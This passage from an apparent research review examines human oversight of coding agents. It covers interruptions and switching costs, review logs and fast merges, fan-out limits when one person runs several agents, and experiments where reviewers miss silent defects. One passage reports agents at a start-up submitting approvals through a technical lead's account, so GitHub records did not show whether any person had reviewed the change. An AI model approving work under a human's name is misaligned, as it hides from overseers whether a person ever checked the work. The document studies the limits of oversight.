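The trial also shows that workload can easily be mistaken for an effect of switching. Among clinicians who could open up to four records at once, wrong-patient orders rose with the number of records open, but this association largely disappeared when Adelman and colleagues accounted for clinical setting. Outpatient clinicians tended to open one record at a time and rarely made these errors, while clinicians in hospital wards and emergency departments opened more records at once and made more errors. Errors were most frequent in inpatient critical care and obstetrics, according to *Leveraging Health IT to Test Solutions That Are Replicable, Scalable*, a page from AHRQ, the US agency that funded the research.

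The false effect can be large. Suppose there were 100,000 outpatient sessions and 100,000 inpatient sessions, with the error rates and shares of single-record sessions from the four-record group, and the number of open records made no difference to errors within either setting. Over both settings together, sessions with one record open would still have about 77 errors per 100,000, and sessions with several open would have about 138. Someone who ignored the setting would conclude that opening several records raises errors by nearly 80%.

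The messaging study has the same problem when it compares days. Busy days bring more messages and more orders, and every order is another chance to choose the wrong patient. Lou and colleagues adjusted for both patients and orders, but the number of ordering sessions had a much stronger association with errors than messages did. The odds of an error were 2.65 times as high on days with 39 ordering sessions as on days with 6. Because workload is so strongly associated with errors, a slightly imperfect adjustment for it could produce a difference of 10%. They acknowledge that heavy messaging may reflect heavy workload, and they could not adjust for how complex the patients' conditions were.

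In Westbrook and colleagues' emergency department study, errors were not associated with the ratio of patients to doctors, which is weak evidence against the workload explanation. But that ratio described the whole department, and an individual doctor can be overloaded even when the department is quiet.

Messages can also come after the error. Garrod and colleagues report that nurses catch some wrong-patient orders, often because the order doesn't fit the patient's condition. If a nurse messages the doctor about one, the doctor may cancel it and reorder it for the right patient. The log for that day will then include both the error and the extra message. Daily totals can't show whether a message distracted the doctor or led her to correct the error.

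Clinicians often blame interruptions for their errors. Garrod and colleagues cite a study that attributed more than 80% of wrong-patient orders to interruptions. But clinicians are interrupted so often that many correct orders also follow an interruption, and a count of errors alone can't show whether errors are more common after an interruption.

Some interruptions carry urgent information, so removing them could do harm. In *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation*, emergency doctors had to check heart tracings for signs of a heart attack while listening to a medical student present a patient. Switching tasks was not associated with how accurately they read the tracings. In a real emergency department, a doctor who refused that interruption could leave a heart attack untreated. Similarly, a reviewer who silences all her agents' notifications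 to concentrate on one diff may miss that another agent is about to pay the wrong supplier.

### Slips of action and missed faults

Nearly all of these mistakes are errors of action. A doctor who orders Mr Adams's drug for Mrs Brown may have chosen the right drug but entered the order in the wrong patient's record. Someone supervising several agents can make the same slip by typing an instruction into the wrong agent's window. The hospital findings apply fairly directly to that kind of mistake, and a clear label on each window might help, as a patient's photograph seems to.

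These findings apply much less to Mira, who has to notice a fault in an agent's work. Her task is closer to that of the radiologists who took phone calls in the middle of a case, or of doctors who check AI-drafted messages to patients.

The hospital studies contain a little evidence about how people notice errors, but only their own errors. In *Workflow interruption and nurses' mental workload in electronic health record tasks*, an observational study, more interruption was associated with more errors and near errors, and nurses could correct 68% of the errors themselves. Garrod and colleagues found very little research on how clinicians catch their own wrong-patient orders, though some doctors said they usually noticed when they reviewed the order after signing it. Those doctors already know which patient they meant, whereas Mira has to work out the requirement from the specification before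 she can tell that the agent's code breaks it.

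## What do software review records show?

Review tools log when someone opens a pull request, who comments on it and when someone merges it. These logs cover far more reviews than any experiment. Many of the reviews are of agents' code, so Mira's work would appear in them. The logs are much less useful for judging how closely anyone read the code.

### Advice from before agents

Guides to code review commonly recommend stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. The advice comes from a study at Cisco, published in 2006 by SmartBear, a company that sells review software. The study covered about 2,500 reviews by 50 developers over ten months. Reviewers found fewer defects per line when they read faster than roughly 500 lines an hour or reviewed more than about 400 lines at once.

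The study was large for its time, but it is weak evidence for a time limit. The researchers did not assign reviewers to short or long sessions. They also did not plant defects, so they could count the defects reviewers found but not the ones they missed. Finding defects may also have slowed the reviewers down, because a reviewer who finds a defect has to stop and write it up. Among mammogram readers in England, where missed cancers often came to light later, there was no measurable fall in detection after two hours.

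The work has also changed since 2006, when the person who wrote a change could usually explain it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). At 500 lines an hour, a reviewer gets through 750 lines in 90 minutes, and an agent can write that much in a few minutes.

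After an interruption, code reviewers in *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) went straight back to judging the code or choosing what to read next in two thirds of cases. In the other third, they started again and reread everything. None of the radiologists who took phone calls did that. Rereading is slow, but it would give Mira a second chance to notice the problem in her fourth file.

### What reviewers reported in 2026

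Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) give the largest recent account of reviewers' experience in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. They interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. They asked how often some problems occurred, and asked people who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding whether some had become more or less common.

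| Problem | Occurs at least half the time | More common now | Less common now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |

More than half of respondents (56%) also said that reviewing drained them mentally more than before, while 24% disagreed. Some 53% said they had less patience and focus for it, while 19% disagreed. People who used AI to help with reviews reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because people with the most to review were the most likely to try it.

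All of these results are self-reports, and reviewers can report feeling tired but not how many faults they missed. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved its intended problem but broke the way people usually view their mail, which the team noticed only after merging the fix. The survey can't show how often that happens. About 9% of the people invited took part, and those who found reviewing a burden may have been more willing to answer. The comparisons with the past also rely on smaller groups, of 242 to 322 people, and on their memory of how reviewing used to feel.

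The survey has even less on fragmented review. Some interviewees said they switched contexts more than before, while others considered switching a normal part of the job or a personal strength. Developers had also complained about context switching earlier, and *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) lists it among the main challenges to review quality that they named.

When asked how they now managed their attention, 21% of respondents said they grouped related reviews to avoid unnecessary switching. Grouping was the least used of eight strategies and ranked last for helpfulness among people who had tried them, but it may be no less helpful than average. Newman and colleagues estimated a 9% probability that it would rank first, with an interval from 5% to 13%. That interval includes 12.5%, the probability for each strategy if all eight were equally helpful. Setting aside more time for review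 was one of the two highest-ranked strategies, at 16%.

### How many agent-written pull requests get a review?

Much of the repository research uses AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by five coding agents on GitHub. Its most studied part contains 33,596 pull requests opened in fairly popular projects between December 2024 and July 2025. The agents in it are more than a year behind current ones.

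Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted who had reviewed these pull requests and compared agents' pull requests with people's in projects that had both. The last two columns here are calculated from their counts.

| Pull requests | Number | No recorded review | Reviewed only by AI | Reviewed by at least one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By agents, all projects | 33,596 | 61% | 23% | 16% |
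| By agents, shared projects | 9,616 | 29% | 41% | 30% |
| By people, shared projects | 5,574 | 35% | 35% | 31% |

In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, a person reviewed almost the same share of each. The low share in the first row is therefore weak evidence that people hardly look at agents' work. Most of the difference between the first two rows must come from the projects, some of which record few reviews of anything. Comparing all agent-written pull requests with human-written ones from busier projects would make a difference between projects look like a difference in how people treat agents.

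*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed projects over time and found that more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, close to the steady rate for human-written ones. Figures from the first half of 2025 may therefore overstate how much agent-written code now goes unreviewed.

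In Agarwal and colleagues' data, agent-written pull requests got more independent review than human-written ones if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less if she counts as the author. That developer was the only person who examined 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, whereas 21.5% of human-written ones had no reviewer but their author. Her review matters for human oversight because she is the one supervising the agent, but it is also the review that a project's records are most likely to miss.

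### Merged within six minutes

Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, used the same part of AIDev to measure how long pull requests stay open. Of the agent-written pull requests that developers merged, 57.7% were merged within six minutes of opening. Those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to be merged. In a comparison within the same projects, 9.6% of agent-written pull requests were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of human-written ones.

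Six minutes is enough to read about 50 lines at the fastest pace that the Cisco study supports. People may have read more of this code than that, because the clock starts when someone opens the pull request, and the review may already be over by then. Suppose Mira spends half an hour with Claude Code, reads the diff in her editor, runs the tests and asks for two corrections. She then opens a pull request and merges it a minute later. The log shows a one-minute merge without a review, the same as if she had read nothing.

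This explanation is plausible for several reasons. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor open pull requests through the developer's own account, often after the developer has worked with the agent on their own machine. The person behind an agent-written pull request was also more likely to be an owner or member of the project (43.8%, compared with 27.8% for human-written pull requests). Many of the changes are also easy to check. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026), the most common tasks for agents were documentation, dependency updates and tests.

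Local custom also matters a lot. Whether an agent-written pull request drew any review or comment depended mostly on which project received it. Differences between projects also accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long pull requests stayed open, even after Russo adjusted for the change, the agent and the project's visible features. Some projects may use pull requests mainly to keep a history or to start automatic tests. In those projects, a developer who merges at once is following the usual procedure and may or may not have read the code.

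A quick merge leaves no time for a careful reading after the pull request opened. If an agent made a large change overnight while nobody was watching, a quick merge is a warning sign. But merge time alone isn't enough to distinguish those cases from Mira's.

Slow merges and recorded approvals are just as ambiguous. A pull request may wait two days and then get thirty seconds of attention. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a start-up where agents submitted approvals through the technical lead's account. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals by the lead, and its records didn't show whether a person had made the decision or read the change.

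### More comments, fewer of them from people

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people, all from popular Python projects. Pull requests by four of the five agents drew more comments on average than human ones, and the difference was statistically significant for Copilot, Cursor and Devin. Codex's drew significantly fewer. The higher averages for most agents are the opposite of what one would expect if reviewers approved agents' work with little scrutiny.

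A finding that holds for four of five agents may not hold for most agent-written pull requests, because Codex produced 64% of those the researchers collected. A study that pools all agents therefore mostly describes Codex. This may be one reason why Agarwal and colleagues, who used a different collection, found less discussion of agents' work than of people's.

Many comments also come from other AI systems. The next table, calculated from Duma and colleagues' totals, shows the average number of comments per reviewed pull request in the shared projects.

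| Comments per reviewed pull request | Written by an agent | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| From AI reviewers | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| From people | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| From people, without commands to agents or automatic tools | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Agents' pull requests drew more comments overall (3.4 against 2.7) but fewer from people, so a total that combines comments from people and machines could rise while human attention fell. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test. Even the last row includes brief remarks like "thanks", so it overstates how much people said about the code.

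Comments per line can fall when a team produces more code, even if its reviewers comment as much as before. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while the number of human review comments per line declined. If a team writes ten comments on 1,000 lines in one month and ten on 3,000 lines in the next, its rate falls by two thirds. The decline still matters because each line gets less human attention on average, but it doesn't show that reviewers became careless.

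Fewer comments do not necessarily mean more defects. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also traced later bugs to the changes that introduced them. Agents' pull requests were about as likely as people's to introduce a bug, or less likely, and most of the differences were not significant. This could reflect good review, good code or easy tasks.

### Do busier reviewers let more defects through?

Reviewers approve more often and comment less as they see more of agents' work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests, with 11,429 reviews in total. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the time in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last, while their comments on specific lines fell 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects declined during those months,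 so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload fits this pattern best, but they had no measure of the code's quality. If the agents improved, a reviewer with an unchanged threshold for objecting would approve more and find less to comment on. If the code stayed the same, her threshold had probably risen, as Ben's is higher than Ana's. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which pull requests were faulty.

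The workload part of the explanation is also uncertain. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which could mean that reviewers had longer queues. But Yu and colleagues didn't count how many other reviews each reviewer had waiting, and they found no significant link between this delay and approval.

Studies of human-written code come closer to measuring missed defects. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews in which reviewers caught a security defect with 374 in which they missed one, all from Google's Chromium OS project. Defects were more likely to be missed when the developer had done more reviews in total. The researchers recommended sharing reviews out more evenly to prevent fatigue.

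A lifetime total is a poor measure of current workload, though. It also reflects experience, and *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) concludes that more experienced reviewers are associated with fewer defects after release. The most experienced people may get the hardest changes to review, which would make them look worse than they are. Neither result shows what happens when the same reviewer has ten reviews open instead of two.

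A 2015 study of Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, measured workload more directly. Kononenko and colleagues linked bugs to the reviewed changes that had introduced them and found that reviewers had missed bugs in more than half of the changes. The reviewer's workload was one of the factors associated with review quality. This is the closest log research has come to measuring the effect of a busy schedule on missed defects, but the study didn't measure switching between tasks, and people wrote all the changes.

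Other studies have mostly linked workload to delay. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes a study of WebKit, the software behind Apple's Safari browser, in which reviews took longer when reviewers had more reviews waiting. Microsoft cut review times by 14% to 21% with a tool that took account of each candidate's open reviews when suggesting a reviewer. Neither result shows whether reviewers caught more problems.

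### Interruptions that leave no record

Review logs are good for measuring volume, delay and comments. They rarely record interruptions, and they record missed defects only when someone later finds the defect and traces it back to the review. During a forty-minute gap between two comments, a reviewer could have been on the phone, reviewing another agent's diff or reading carefully.

*Breaks and Code Quality* (2023) sets out a plan to count gaps between a developer's recorded activities on a project as interruptions and test whether the code got worse afterwards. This may work for someone who leaves a project for a month and forgets how it works, but it can't identify a five-minute call. The study also concerns people writing code rather than reviewing it. *The CESAW dataset* (2021) describes a rarer kind of log, in which developers recorded how many minutes they lost to interruptions during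 each work session. The log doesn't give the number of interruptions, so one half-hour meeting looks the same as ten three-minute questions.

Some organisations already have the data needed for better records. Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues (2026), in *Group versus Individual Review Requests*, analysed 66,318 sets of changes to Firefox, of which 25.6% later turned out to have broken something that used to work. Changes sent to a group of reviewers, any of whom could respond, caused fewer of these regressions than changes sent to a named person. Developers at Mozilla thought that group requests also spread the work more evenly. That might explain the difference, but the analysis didn't include reviewer workload.

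The same logs record when each reviewer acted on each change. A researcher could count how many other reviews a person handled in the hour before approving a change, then compare regressions after busy and quiet hours for the same reviewer. The comparison would need to adjust for the size and difficulty of the changes, and it would miss any regression that nobody had found yet. It would still measure the effect of switching better than approval rates or merge times do. Even in their interruption experiment, Ma and colleagues reported only review times.

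## What happens when one person runs several agents at once?

Many of the gaps in a reviewer's day come from waiting for agents. When Mira asks an agent to fix a bug, she doesn't know whether it will take two minutes or twenty. If she starts a second agent while she waits, she may be halfway through reading one agent's work when the other stops.

### Waiting for one agent

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied these micro-waits in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, starting with interviews of 12 people at a large technology company. Nearly all of them used agents several times a day, but they still found it hard to guess how long a run would take. One said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour".

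The 12 participants weren't happy either watching the agent or doing something else while they waited. Ten often watched it to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing it look in the wrong folder. But most found the trace hard to follow and felt that watching it wasted their time. Eleven switched to other work, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. These side activities tended to hold their attention longer than they had intended.

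A countdown to the end of each wait would help, but Pu and colleagues couldn't build a reliable one. They had a language model predict the length of the wait from the user's prompt and the first signs of progress, and the predictions were inaccurate and usually too long. Compile times are easier to forecast, and Pu and colleagues suspect this is because agents branch and backtrack as they work.

The researchers then built Sidecar, a chat panel that sits next to the agent in the same browser tab. Sidecar reads the agent's trace and unfinished output, lists choices the agent has made that the user never specified, and suggests ideas to explore. It can't change the agent's work. Sixteen people each spent about 15 minutes on one task with Sidecar and about 15 minutes on another without it. Half of them made short promotional videos, and half built small web tools and games. The researchers encouraged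 participants to spend the waits as they normally would.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waits logged | 56 | 63 |
| Median wait | 76 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 46% | 11% |
| Share of waiting time on other tabs | 35% | 13% |
| "My attention drifted away from the task" (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

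The 35% figure probably understates how often people's attention was elsewhere. It covers other browser tabs but not other programs, and one participant picked up a phone while keeping the agent on the screen, which the log would record as staying with the agent.

With Sidecar, people felt less fragmented but rated the work as twice as demanding. They welcomed some of the extra thinking, because it was about their own task. The rest went into interpreting Sidecar's suggestions and relating them to what the agent was doing.

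Pu and colleagues did not measure how many errors people caught, plant faults in the agents' work, or check whether the finished videos and tools were right. Two of their survey questions come close to measuring oversight: whether people understood what the AI was doing, and whether they noticed choices it had made that they hadn't asked for. Ratings on both were slightly higher with Sidecar, but neither difference was statistically significant.

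In interviews after the tasks, six people said Sidecar had helped them discover an unwanted decision while the agent was still running. But many also said they paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code in the main chat, so they could easily overlook a fault that Sidecar didn't list.

### Two things to watch at once

After a phone call, Mira mainly loses time to the resumption lag. Pu and colleagues argue that leaving a running agent is different because the person then has to monitor two things at once. Mira has to do the side task and keep checking whether the agent has finished, stalled or asked her something.

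Six of their participants described being pulled out of a side task to look at the agent. One said, "your vigilance is everywhere". The side task therefore becomes fragmented too. If Mira is reviewing another agent's diff, she will keep breaking off to look at a run that may not need her. This evidence is self-reported. The study recorded how long participants were away from the agent, but not how well they did their side tasks.

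Developers who run several agents report the same strain. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers experienced in running coding agents in parallel. They usually started another session because they were waiting for the first. Eight of the 14 typically ran three sessions at a time, and the most anyone had run at once on their own machine was eight.

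Errors and requests for clarification needed an immediate response, but they were the signals people missed most consistently. People would return to a session and find that the agent had been waiting for an answer. Ten of the 14 people had arranged their screens to show every session at once, but even they often missed an update when they briefly turned away.

They also lost track of their own intentions. One person concentrated on the details in one window and then couldn't remember, or even find, what they had told the agent in another. Mira's forgotten doubt about the reset link is the same kind of lapse, and a person running three agents has three sets of instructions and doubts to remember.

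### How many people work this way?

In mid-2026, running agents in parallel was normal at OpenAI and much less common among its customers. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) analysed how people used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, during one week in June. It counted two agents as concurrent if they worked in separate threads at the same time for more than 30 seconds. That week, 67.4% of users with company accounts and 63.9% of individual users never ran two agents at once. Most of the others never ran more than two. Among OpenAI's staff, only 10.7% never ran more than one agent at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at once.

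Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026), published the same month, reports a much higher share, with more than 60% of Codex users running more than one task at once at some point during the day, up from less than half in mid-April. The article doesn't explain what counts as running a task. If it includes tasks waiting for the user's reply, the share would be higher than one based only on agents that are working. The stricter figure is a safer estimate of how many people were supervising several working agents, though the Axios figure is better evidence that the practice was growing.

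The heaviest users have far more agent work than they could check closely. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee ran agents for a total of 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, which is possible only with several agents running at once, some of them presumably overnight. If one of them spent an eight-hour day only checking, they would have less than seven minutes for each hour of agent work.

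### Missing failures while doing something else

Research on automation gives a reason to expect missed errors as well as delay. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people do a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the experiment tested whether participants noticed them.

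For some participants, the routine always caught the same share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, its reliability alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine detected substantially fewer of its failures than people with the changing one. But when watching for malfunctions was the only task, people detected failures very well, and it made no difference whether the routine's reliability changed.

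The failures were visible, but people missed them when tracking and fuel management competed for their attention. The vigilance decrement doesn't explain this well, because people did better when they watched only a single display, which is more monotonous.

Later studies found the same pattern. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, reports that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it, so a senior developer who is used to juggling tasks may also be susceptible.

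People may have good reasons to monitor automation less closely, even though the word "complacency" suggests laziness. If the automation usually works, their attention is more useful on a task that will certainly go wrong if they neglect it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI, participants said they checked less when the stakes were low, time was short, the task bored them or they trusted the AI. They often did this deliberately, to free their attention for something else, but sometimes they didn't notice they were checking less. One person realised it only when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

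A person who is busy elsewhere may never look at the faulty item, as when Mira skips a file after a phone call. Suppose Mira catches 80% of the faults in the work she examines, but examines only 80% of the work when three agents are running. She then catches 64% of all the faults. Telling her to be more suspicious wouldn't help her catch faults in work she hasn't opened.

The flight simulation is more like watching agents live than reading their finished work. Unlike the constant routine, agents may also be dependable on one kind of task and poor on another. This variation could keep people alert, as the alternating reliability did, but only if they notice it.

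Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, expect the problem to be worse with agents. They point out that an agent's user has to pursue her own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. They also draw on Bainbridge's 1983 argument, known as the irony of automation, that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared she is when it fails. They argue from earlier research, so their paper can't show how large the effect is for people who supervise several agents.

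### How many agents can one person serve?

Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines that one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time, N, is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction effort, I, is roughly the time a person needs to deal with it before it can carry on alone. One robot therefore takes up this share of the person's time:

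share = I / (I + N)

Fan-out is one divided by that share:

fan-out = (I + N) / I = N / I + 1

For an agent, N is the length of a run, and I is the time needed to review the result and give the next instruction. If Mira's agents run for 10 minutes and each review and next instruction take her 4 minutes, one agent occupies her for 4 minutes in every 14, so she can handle 14 / 4, or 3.5, agents. The other form of the formula gives the same answer, because she has time to review 2.5 other agents during one agent's 10-minute run, and counting that agent makes 3.5.

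Cummings, Goodrich and others later extended the model to include waiting time and switch costs. If W is the time lost on each visit to waiting or reorientation, then

fan-out = N / (I + W) + 1

With 2 minutes of reorientation per visit, Mira can serve 10 / 6 + 1, or about 2.7 agents, and she completes 10 reviews an hour instead of 15. The next table shows how the result changes with other times, in minutes.

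| Run | Review | Reorientation | Agents served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 8 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 1.25 | 4 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 21 |

Doubling the length of the runs helps little if the reviews also get longer, as in the third row. An agent that writes code for twice as long usually gives its reviewer more to read, whereas a robot's operator doesn't necessarily have more to do after a longer drive. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. Even at 140 lines a minute, an agent writing without interruption for ten minutes would produce 1,400 lines, which would take 35 minutes to read at 40 lines a minute and reduce fan-out to 1.3. This is an extreme case, because agents spend part of each run reading files and running tests.

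The fourth row uses a wait of 75 seconds, about the median in the Sidecar study. If each review takes four minutes, Mira has almost no time for a second agent during a wait that short. If reorientation takes two minutes, the first agent will finish before she has found her place in the second one's work.

All of these figures are optimistic. The formula works best when agents finish one at a time, at even intervals. Real runs end unpredictably, so two agents may finish together, and at other times Mira may have nothing to review for five minutes. Olsen and Goodrich also note that interaction effort rises as a person adds robots, because the person has to remember the state of each one. For Mira, reorientation might take two minutes with two agents and three minutes with five.

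Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report in *Fan-Out Revisited* that their newer model predicts fan-out more accurately than models based on neglect time. The simple formula is still useful for showing how reorientation reduces fan-out, but a company can't use it to determine how many agents to give each employee.

### More throughput, unknown quality

The last two rows of the table show that fan-out measures throughput. If Mira cuts each review from four minutes to two, she can serve as many agents as she could before reorientation time was included. If she approves each result after a thirty-second glance, she can serve 21. In the formula, a visit ends when the agent can start work again, whether or not the reviewer noticed the fault.

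It can also give a rough idea of how little attention each agent gets. Interaction effort is hard to observe, because most of it is thinking. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, therefore measure how long robots stay active and how many a person keeps going, then use the equation to work out the effort. The same calculation for agents is

time per visit = run length / (number of agents − 1)

Someone who keeps six agents constantly busy with 10-minute runs can spend only 2 minutes on each visit, including any time she needs to reorient. At the fastest pace that the Cisco study supports, she could review about 17 lines. She might compensate by relying on automatic tests. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code, which would let silent defects through.

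The length of an agent's run is also a poor measure of its neglect time. In Olsen and Goodrich's simplest example, a robot drives in a straight line until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Its operator loses some time but can see that something is wrong. An agent that misreads a requirement in its second minute may keep working until the tenth with no visible sign of a problem. By Olsen and Goodrich's definition, its neglect time was two minutes, even though it ran for ten. They recognise a version of this problem, in which a robot closes in on its target quickly while driving into a dead end.

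Having too many agents also creates pressure to review faster. If Mira runs four agents and spends six minutes on each visit, a full round takes her 24 minutes. In that time, each agent works for 10 minutes, has her attention for six and sits idle for eight. Idle time does no harm in itself, but one developer told Long and colleagues that late responses were "wasting my agent's time". Someone who feels that way may shorten her reviews when she should run fewer agents.

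Questions from agents add another queue for the person running them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two agents that stop at the same time. One is building a sales report and asks which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout page and asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The paper also cites an internal Anthropic study in which employees described managing competing requests like these and building tools to sort them.

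In Wang and colleagues' mathematical model, each agent can search for missing information, work on other parts of its task or ask the person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. An agent with plenty of other work left can be better off asking early, because the answer may arrive while it is still busy. The best question to answer first depends on everything else that is waiting, so no rule that scores each agent separately is always optimal. Wang and colleagues tested a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay one another. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's cost, as measured in the model, was on average 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for deciding when to ask.

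The model accounts for delay, searching, interruptions and the person's time, but not mistakes, because it assumes every answer is correct. In the model, Mira's answer about discounts is as reliable when she has just been thinking about time zones as when she has the checkout code fresh in mind. If switching makes her answers worse, a schedule that minimises delay could still be bad.

A person who runs several agents at once can still review their work one change at a time. In the newsletter article *New trend*, Gergely quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who starts several agents but reviews and merges only one significant change at a time. This avoids leaving several reviews half-finished, though the other agents can still interrupt with questions. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, told Gergely that he now runs parallel agents less than before: "it's only so much my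 mind can review!"

Better tools can raise throughput, but that doesn't show whether people still catch errors. Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot, which helps developers plan which tasks can run in parallel, keeps a record of each session and shows on a dashboard which agents need attention. Sixteen developers worked on two sets of six small programming tasks, one with the tool and one without, and had 20 minutes for each set.

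With ParallelPilot, the developers completed an average of 5.7 of the six tasks instead of 4.2, and finished 63% more tasks per minute. The largest number of agents they ran at once rose from 2.3 to 3.3 on average. They also reported that keeping track of the agents took less effort and that they switched contexts less. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong. Long and colleagues left code review out of the tasks to concentrate on coordination, so the developers could move on to the next task without reading the agents' code.

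## Do people catch agents' errors when they return to finished work?

In experiments with known errors, reviewers usually miss about half of the errors or more, even when nobody interrupts them. Some researchers plant the errors in AI output, while others let an agent work and find its errors by checking the results by hand.

### Silent defects in code that passes its tests

*Looks Fine to Me* reports the most detailed of these experiments. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people, most of them intermediate Python programmers, complete six small programming tasks with a coding agent. In each task, the agent wrote one function directly into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and run a set of automatic checks. They could submit their work only after the checks passed, but were warned in the instructions that passing didn't guarantee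 correct code.

The agent's first version was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it failed visibly, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the remaining two it passed the checks but contained a silent defect. In one of these, a billing task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a balance above zero.

People readily identified the visible failures but resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They rarely skipped checking altogether. The next table, calculated from the researchers' counts, shows how far people got with the 43 defects they didn't resolve.

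| Where the review fell short | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In more than half of the failures, the reviewer relied on general checks that could easily miss the defect. To find the billing error by testing, a person had to remember the refund rule and think of a case that would break it. An interruption could plausibly disrupt that kind of check more than a general one. If Mira forgets which requirement she was tracing, she can still rerun the tests and ask the agent whether the code is correct, and may then feel that she has reviewed the code.

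Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not associated with success.

People resolved more silent defects after seeing their results from the first three tasks, rising from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They did some extra checking in about 92% of cases in both rounds, but in the second they more often recognised the defect. One participant said the results had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Reviewers at work seldom get such quick and complete feedback, so the first-round figure may be closer to ordinary practice.

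### High confidence, weak discrimination

People were nearly as confident when they left a silent defect unresolved as when they resolved it. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.12 for unresolved defects and 4.30 for resolved ones. Rechecking only the work that reviewers felt unsure about would therefore leave most of these defects in place.

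People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other. On a five-point scale, they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher for the defect they resolved. However, they gave these ratings after finishing each task, so finding and fixing a bug may have made them feel more thorough.

Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often people wrongly suspected correct code, so their results can't show whether people were bad at telling correct code from incorrect code or were reluctant to call code incorrect. Kaufman and Murali (2026) ran an experiment that can distinguish these explanations, reported in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They asked 86 programmers to judge ten AI-written assertions each, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a program's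 result. For a function that returns the items two lists share, an assertion might state that every item returned appears in both lists.

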